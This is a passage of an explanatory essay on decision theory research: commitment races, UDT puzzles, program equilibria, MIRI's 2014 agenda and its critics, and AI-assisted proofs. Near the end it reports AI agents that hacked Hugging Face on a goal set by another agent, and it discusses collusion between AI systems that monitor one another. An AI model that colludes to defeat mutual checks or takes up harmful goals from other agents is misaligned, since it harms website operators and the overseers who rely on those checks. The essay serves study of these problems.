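Here, one agent moves before another if it settles its choice before it has learned about the other's, regardless of clock time. If a program that runs on Monday simulates one that will run on Tuesday and adapts to the result, while the Tuesday program ignores the Monday program, then the Tuesday program has in effect moved first. An agent can therefore move earlier by thinking less. Choosing a policy updatelessly amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so there is pressure to do it as soon as possible.

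Two agents can also make commitments without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, the product rule from *Geometric UDT*. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two players must divide $10 and the second can't use more than $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.25 and the second $3.75. If each player commits to the standard that favours it, their demands total $11.25, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

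One objection is that such capable agents would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo replied that they would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit while they are still foolish. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people can seldom bind themselves irrevocably, whereas a program may be able to do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was large.

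*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, accepts that two agents who commit blindly could destroy each other, but disputes the "time pressure" that supposedly forces them to commit so quickly. A mandatory delay before commitments become binding might also help. When the delay ended, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had done. But everyone would have to adopt the rule, and the final decisions could start a new race.

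Demski thought that these races exposed a fault in UDT. Against opponents who update, a UDT agent has the advantage because it can set its policy and let them respond. When two UDT agents meet, each tries to set a policy that the other will respond to, and each refuses to look at the other's choice before making its own. Demski described the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision. Ordinary agents also have to choose simultaneously in many games, but they can use past experience to guess what the other will do.

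### A few CDT agents among many UDT agents

Dai's 2023 list of open problems includes a population made up mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents among them. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody can tell who is who. The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Let *c* be the proportion of CDT agents. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, and all the UDT agents choosing alike:

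- a UDT agent cooperates and gets 2(1 − *c*) on average
- a CDT agent defects and gets 3(1 − *c*) + *c* = 3 − 2*c*

If the UDT agents all defected, everyone would get 1, so they do better by cooperating as long as *c* is below one half. When *c* is 10%, a UDT agent gets 1.8 and a CDT agent gets 2.8.

One of the main arguments for UDT is that agents who follow other theories would want to rewrite themselves to be more like UDT agents. A CDT agent in this population wouldn't, because it would lose a point. A UDT agent wouldn't turn itself into a CDT agent either, because it would expect the other UDT agents to make the same change, and they would all get 1 point.

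Several people replied to Dai. One said that it is always an advantage if others think your choice is linked to theirs and you know it isn't, much as it helps to be able to cheat undetected. Another replaced the CDT agents with UDT agents who wake up in red rooms while everyone else wakes up in blue ones. The agents in red rooms can tell that they belong to a small group, so they might coordinate on defecting against the majority. On this view, the CDT agents do no better than UDT agents labeled "CDT" would.

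The comparison fails when the proportions are reversed. A few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain nothing, because the majority defects, but a majority of UDT agents wearing stickers would cooperate. The sticker also has to be part of the agents' prior. If they learn their room's colour later, they should probably ignore it and cooperate.

Another suggestion was that members of the larger group do worse because they in effect care about more agents. Dai rejected this because a UDT agent would exploit another UDT agent if doing so had no bad consequences for itself.

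The puzzle shows that an agent can have good reason not to want to be a UDT agent, depending on which theories the agents around it follow. It doesn't show that the UDT agents choose badly, because they can't get 3 − 2*c* by defecting, since on their theory the others would defect too.

### Chicken against a rock

Kosoy replied with an argument that no theory can pick out a single best outcome in every game. Suppose there were an ideal theory, X, that did. In chicken, the payoffs might be as follows, with the row player's first:

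| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose decision theory X plays Chicken against a rock with "straight" written on it. Any sensible theory swerves, so X gets 1 and the rock gets 3. When X plays against itself, the situation is symmetrical, so the outcome must be too. The two copies might, for example, flip a shared coin to decide who goes straight, for an average of 2 each. The rock therefore does better against X than X does against itself.

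Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory, so the example doesn't raise the same puzzle as the CDT agents. This is true, but any agent that can commit to the rock's behaviour can adopt it. One also can't dismiss the case as one can dismiss a world that punishes an agent for its source code, because X responds only to what its opponent will do. But behaving like a rock doesn't solve the problem, since two rocks crash and get nothing.

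In an earlier discussion, Slepnev also said that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because which player is best depends on which other players exist. Another commenter explained that if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which players one meets.

Demski agreed but thought this missed his complaint. A single agent also has no policy that is best in every environment, but it can still find the best policy given its beliefs about the environment, and most people are content with that. In a game, one player's beliefs have to cover how the other will choose, which may depend on the other's beliefs about the first. Demski wanted an account of how players could reasonably arrive at such beliefs, and UDT didn't supply one.

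The rock argument therefore rules out a theory that does at least as well as every rival against every opponent. The 2014 agenda had the weaker goal of identifying the best action for a *given* agent in a *given* environment. If the opponent's program is fixed and the payoffs depend only on what the agent does, some action earns the most. Nobody has found a satisfactory general way to define what each action would earn, or proved that none exists.

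When an agent's opponent follows the same decision theory, the environment depends on the theory itself, and several ways of completing the theory may each be consistent. In chicken, for example, a rule that the older program goes straight would work as well as a shared coin flip if both programs followed it. A correct account of logical counterfactuals would not by itself determine which rule to use.

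### Bargaining by lowering demands

Kosoy accepted that there would be no unique answer and proposed infra-Bayesian haggling, a way for agents to reach one of the possible answers. Each agent starts with its most optimistic hypotheses, those under which it could guarantee itself the most, and moves to less optimistic ones until it finds one that holds up. In a game whose rules everyone knows, each player first tries for its best possible payoff and then gradually lowers its demands. As soon as some group of players can guarantee all its members what they are asking for, the group fixes its strategy, and the remaining players continue to lower their demands.

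In Slepnev's number game with fractions allowed, two players who start at $10 and come down at the same speed stop at $5 each. If one comes down twice as fast as the other, the faster player stops at about $3.33 and the slower one at about $6.67. The speed depends partly on the agent's prior and how much it discounts the future, and no choice of prior is best in every game.

Kosoy applied this to a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Three hagglers with the same prior all cooperate. If their priors differ, they may settle on an outcome in which two cooperate and the third defects. A CDT agent in Dai's puzzle could therefore become a haggler and still be the one who defects, so it need not lose by changing. To make this precise, she modelled the CDT agent as a learner in which a slow process chooses the algorithm that a fast process uses to play. She argued that at least one kind of haggler would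 do no worse than CDT in this game.

While working out this answer, Kosoy realized that some of her thinking had been confused and withdrew several claims. She had said that hagglers converge to outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, but they don't always. An ordinary infra-Bayesian regret bound is also not enough to make an agent haggle, and she had not yet identified natural conditions that would be sufficient. She didn't know what would happen when a haggler played chicken with a CDT learner. Dai thought her treatment of the puzzle was plausible if the mathematics worked out.

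The proposal doesn't remove the incentive to hold out. The slower player gets more, so each wants to be slower than the other, as long as they still reach an agreement. Kosoy noted that when all players can choose how to haggle, the choice of speed becomes a game much like chicken.

### What open-source game theory has settled

Some of these questions have exact answers when the players are programs that read each other's code. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither designer could do better by submitting a different program. As Duclaux and colleagues explain, two programs that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium, and so are two bounded FairBots with search limits large enough for them to cooperate. A designer who replaced one of the FairBots would get a payoff of at most 2, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

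Letting programs read each other's code thus adds good equilibria without removing the bad one, and can add strange ones. Suppose each program cooperates 1% of the time if the other follows the same rule, and otherwise always defects. Two such programs get 1.01 each on average. A designer who switched to anything else would face constant defection and get at most 1, so neither designer has a reason to switch. Demski expected this kind of trouble even in games that agents play only once. An agent can learn about its opponent by imagining the same game with less time to think, which makes the single game resemble a repeated one, and repeated games have very many equilibria.

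Critch, Dennis and Russell (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022) argue that researchers should first learn to predict the outcome of a single match, because designers who can't foresee what their programs will do are unlikely to be in equilibrium with one another. Their examples use the bounded FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). They prove that CUPOD never exploits anyone.

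The length of the proof search matters even against simple opponents. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters finds no proof of defection and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two CUPODs with a long search defect against each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate. They therefore do worse than two FairBots, even though CUPOD cooperates by default.

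Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, and their work left open the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, which Duclaux and colleagues settled in 2026. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time. This is some evidence about which equilibrium a population will reach, although it comes from one game and a limited set of programs.

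Levine suggests a way to find out how long the FairBots must search before they cooperate. It starts with two specific programs in a weak proof system and records the shortest search that leads them to cooperate, then asks whether that length grows polynomially with the length of the programs. Levine also describes an alternative to proofs, in which a program simulates its opponent and responds to the result. Each program occasionally acts without simulating, so that the simulations don't go on forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have worked out which equilibria such programs can reach.

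Oesterheld and Conitzer have also studied a question that doesn't require choosing among equilibria. Suppose several people would each tell an agent to play a game as well as it can, and nobody can predict how the agents will play. As Levine explains, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether these people could change their agents' options and incentives so that none of the people is worse off, however the agents would have played. They give examples where this is possible, and characterize them by matching outcomes of the original game with outcomes of the modified one.

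## Whether AI alignment needs the answer, and why the work did not converge

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, people delegate a decision to agents and want some guarantee about the result. In its 2014 papers, MIRI raised the more basic question of whether, if nobody can say what a good decision is, designers could still build a capable AI system and let it find the right decision theory for itself.

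### The argument against leaving it to the system

Soares and Fallenstein thought that an intelligent system would replace a flawed decision theory as it improved its own methods. But they argued that the replacement would still have a serious flaw, because an agent judges every proposed change by the theory it already follows. They called the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of evaluating counterfactuals its *optimization target*. Self-improvement helps an agent hit its current target, but gives it no reason to adopt a better one.

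The standard by which a CDT agent judges its choices changes over time, because at each moment the agent treats as fixed whatever its actions can no longer cause. An agent that foresees this at time *t* will rewrite itself to judge all its later choices by what they would have caused as of time *t*. The rewritten agent does well in problems that begin after *t* but still does badly in those that began earlier. Anyone who has its original code can put it in one of these earlier problems.

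Soares and Fallenstein's example is Retro Blackmail, the version of the virus story in which the researcher has stolen the trading program's original code. Once the virus is out, paying costs the program $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands.

Suppose the program gives probability *q* to the researcher's copy leaving itself unpatched, in which case the researcher will expect payment and release the virus. A program that reasons causally thinks its own choice has no effect on *q*. Its expected losses are:

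- without the patch: 100*q* million dollars
- with the patch: 150*q* million dollars

By the program's calculation, the patch is therefore never worth having. If *q* is 1, the program would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing it. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher predicts correctly and collects $100 million. A program that treated its own choice and the copy's as a single choice would compare a loss of $100 million with no loss, and install the patch. Soares and Fallenstein thought EDT was unstable for similar reasons.

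The argument works for an agent that applies CDT consistently, including to changes in itself. Its implications for a system that only roughly follows CDT are less clear. Such a system might read about Retro Blackmail and find the case for the patch convincing, as many people do. Soares and Fallenstein used the pure CDT agent to represent practical systems that approximate causal reasoning, but didn't show how close the approximation has to be for the flaw to remain.

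The agenda also made a broader case for doing the theory first. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they thought nobody could safely delegate to machines. People who understand Bayesian inference can ask a powerful system for better approximations to it. It would be much riskier to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anyone had worked out probability theory, because nobody could be sure they had asked for the right thing.

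Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of AI with that of computer chess in 1836, when Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that search, but a designer who knows the ideal can explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal of this kind for decisions in general. They admitted that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory, but thought this unacceptable where mistakes could kill people.

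### If the problem proved too hard

Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed, or if powerful AI arrived before anyone found one. Designers could build a system that works out which decision theory people would have wanted if they had had more time to think. They called this approach "indirectly normative", a term they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

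The fallback still requires people to trust the system with one very important decision, which it makes using the decision theory it starts with. Even if that theory were CDT, someone would have to specify the system's actions and observations. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the fallback would change the focus of decision theory research without making it unnecessary.

A MIRI employee later denied that the organisation wanted to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". The employee said problems about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are worth studying because they expose gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Evolution produced creatures that reason about probabilities without understanding probability theory. Engineers might manage something similar by trial and error, but they would find it hard to predict which designs were safe or to trace a failure to its cause.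 Soares compared the research to learning the law of gravity before building a rocket. Building the rocket is very different from discovering the law, but it is much easier for someone who knows the law.

Making AI designers less confused is a more defensible aim than installing UDT in a machine, but progress towards it is harder to measure. An AI system that doesn't use UDT is no evidence against that aim, and nobody specified how much less confused the designers would need to be.

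### The 2017 assessment

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had funded MIRI, published a sceptical assessment in 2017. The head of its technical AI safety work considered MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", which includes decision theory and logical uncertainty, and gave these rough credences:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| The research will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
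| Mature results would significantly help, if people did little other alignment research | 20% |
| Other alignment research looks more promising | 75% |
| Mature results would significantly help, allowing for that other research | 10% |

The main doubt was about the kind of result MIRI wanted, a complete, principled description of ideal reasoning. The assessor knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to design an AI system or fix a fault in one. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers said it inspired them, but it had not been applicable to real systems. Useful approximations to an ideal might also be impossible, or might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

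The assessor also gave weight to other experts' opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and they generally thought the work had little potential to reduce risks from AI. Some were impressed by individual papers and most described the papers accurately, so the assessor didn't think misunderstanding explained their skepticism.

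The assessor judged the decision theory work more favourably as philosophy. After talking to a very small number of philosophers who had studied MIRI's work, the assessor was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward. Few professional philosophers supported it, which the assessor put down to social dynamics and poor communication. The assessor did not excuse the rest of the research in the same way, because no comparable group of informed outsiders had praised it.

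The assessor instead favoured training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could learn from people's rules of thumb for handling uncertainty about decision theory, since people manage without having settled the subject. If designers did need a deeper theory, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this in time. The assessor was excited to support some of MIRI's research because few others would fund it, but thought the organisation was already about the right size.

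Soares replied that one shouldn't expect a particular theorem to prevent a particular disaster. Researchers study logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world will face it. He agreed that small early mistakes could matter a great deal, citing an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. But he expected most serious design flaws to produce a system that either didn't work or was obviously misaligned. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of basic theory because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and he considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples.

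Soares's examples show that theory can transform engineering, but they are all successes. They therefore don't show how often attempts at a complete theory of ideal reasoning succeed, which is what the assessor asked.

In a later discussion, a machine learning safety researcher made the similar objection that UDT and logical induction contribute little to understanding game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. The researcher expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI. Another participant answered that probability theory and game theory have a lot to do with how people build such systems. The researcher agreed that a new theory might become as useful, but only if someone found it, understood it thoroughly and applied it before powerful AI arrived by another route. The researcher planned to make moderately powerful systems safe by other means, then use them to help with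 the theory. This is close to the delegation that MIRI had warned against, although people would presumably check the results.

### Systems that nobody designed from principles

Engineers went on to build advanced AI mainly by training it. Levine writes that even the designers of today's systems often can't understand how the systems think except by reading the text they produce while reasoning. The newest models increasingly reason without producing such text. Reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, uses an explicit numerical reward, but the trained system often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal. During training, nobody writes a rule for evaluating the actions the system won't take, so there is no obvious place to insert a theory of counterfactuals.

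The assessor's doubt about applicability has therefore held up well so far, but the hope that systems trained on human reasoning would stay within what people endorse has held up less well. Levine recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for each agent taken alone. These events support MIRI's complaint that people are building agents they don't understand, but they don't show that an account of logical counterfactuals would have helped.

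Training has also made an old thought experiment, the prisoner's dilemma, more relevant in practice. Several deployed agents may run on the same model or know that they belong to the same model family, and some safety methods have AI systems check one another's work. Duclaux and colleagues treat collusion between such systems as mutual cooperation in the dilemma.

One theorem states that if each agent can always change what it does without changing what the other agent observes, the stable outcomes in which neither agent randomizes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, so the agents do not collude. A designer could use this result to decide how much agents should learn about one another, without a general theory of what would have happened if an agent's program had returned something else. But the result covers games with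 known payoffs and a fixed list of programs, and designers know much less than that about the agents they deploy.

### Who stopped and who continued

After 2016, most of the work on logical counterfactuals came from a small group in or near MIRI. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat studied agents built on logical inductors, while Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked on related questions about rationality and games.

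In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong discussion from September 2026, one participant recalled MIRI saying, around 2012 to 2014, that alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and trying to split it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Later, the participant said, MIRI "mostly gave up" on solving its technical agenda in time. The participant, an outsider to MIRI, attributed the decision to a lack of time and didn't suggest that anyone had found the problems insoluble.

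Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the 2014 report on search order and had been "out of the game" for a couple of years, replied in the same discussion that three times the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving alignment. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, and recommended research on increasing human intelligence instead.

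By 2023, Dai had mostly given up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai's list of open problems from that year covers subjects that Dai had previously tried to solve or hoped others would solve, including selfish values, anthropic reasoning, and CDT agents who prosper among UDT agents. The seventh entry is the definition of logical counterfactuals, the central missing part of UDT, which Dai had proposed fourteen years earlier. Dai expected new problems to appear whenever a solution looked close, which is a good reason to study how philosophy makes progress before trying again.

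Dai also thought MIRI had made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance. Dai thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realized, because it left the field with many major open problems instead of one.

Some people continued the work. Demski and colleagues published their theorems on self-modification in 2025. That same year, Wyeth and Marcus Hutter formalized some of the ways that ideal agents fail when they are part of their environment. Kosoy's programme was still active in 2026, and a participant in the September discussion recommended it to mathematicians. Levine started a public collection of open problems to attract more mathematicians, and Duclaux and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich, began working on the games between programs.

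Others moved to related questions about how agents represent the world, which can be studied without defining what follows from an impossible supposition. Eisenstat, who devised the troll bridge problem, developed condensation, a theory of how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into one another.

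### What AI provers have done here

In 2026 AI systems began proving theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and they have helped with one part of this subject. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in which Duclaux and colleagues formalized games between bounded programs, over about two months. The project resolved the match between FairBot and its mirror image, along with several other questions that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open, and refuted one of their examples. In a separate project the same year, Berns formalized the older modal agents, which have no limit on the length of their proofs.

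People still chose the definitions, the statements to prove and the overall structure. This matters because Lean can check that a proof is valid whoever wrote it, but not that a definition captures what anyone meant by "what would happen if". The old worry about delegation has largely gone away for finished proofs, but it remains for the choice of what to prove, which is where the work on logical counterfactuals stalled.

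Researchers who use AI on other foundational questions report something similar. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, one of Lorell's collaborators said that Lorell tries to hand work to language models about once a day. The collaborator said the models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. The researchers said they were still testing the newer models Fable and Sol, and had seen definite improvements, but in the things earlier models already did fairly well.

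That is the experience of one small team, and the models are improving quickly. But a participant in the September discussion gave a reason to expect difficulty however good the models are. The participant called logical counterfactuals "nonexistent objects" and argued that someone has to make philosophical progress on which properties they should have before anyone can prove that something behaves like one. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed.

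### Why researchers did not agree

A shortage of researchers partly explains why the work did not converge. The 2017 assessment found that a lack of money was limiting this kind of research, and the same few names appear on most of the results. More researchers would surely have found more theorems and counterexamples. But one might expect a small group with a shared goal to settle on one approach fairly quickly, whereas this group produced proof-based, graphical, probabilistic and infra-Bayesian theories, among other proposals. Jessica Taylor, for example, suggested understanding counterfactuals through linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that can be used up.

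Some of the reasoning was also never written down in a form that others could test. Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's research and still found the result unpersuasive. Kosoy had not yet published her bargaining theory when she had to withdraw some of her claims about it. Better publication would have exposed errors like these sooner, but it would not have ended the dispute over Troll Bridge. The proof is public, and people still disagree about whether the agent is being foolish.

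Disagreement about what a solution has to do explains more of the failure to converge. Kosoy wants guarantees for agents that learn, Demski wants agents that see no reason to rewrite themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares judge theories by how well their followers do. A theory can meet one of these standards and fail another, as infra-Bayesianism does when its agents give up the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Demski once observed that even the problem depends on where one starts. Someone who leans towards EDT mostly has trouble making updatelessness work, while someone who leans towards CDT mostly has trouble finding the right counterfactuals for UDT.

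The question may have no answer in the form in which MIRI asked it. Soares and Fallenstein allowed for this in 2014, and the record since then gives their doubt some support. Researchers often got definite answers when they fixed the programs, the payoffs and the standard of success, as in Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT and the proof that FairBots cooperate. But when they looked for the one correct way to suppose something impossible, each proposal suited some examples and failed on others. This could be because "what would happen" has several legitimate meanings for a program. It could also be because the question is hard and has a single answer that nobody has found, which no impossibility theorem yet rules out.
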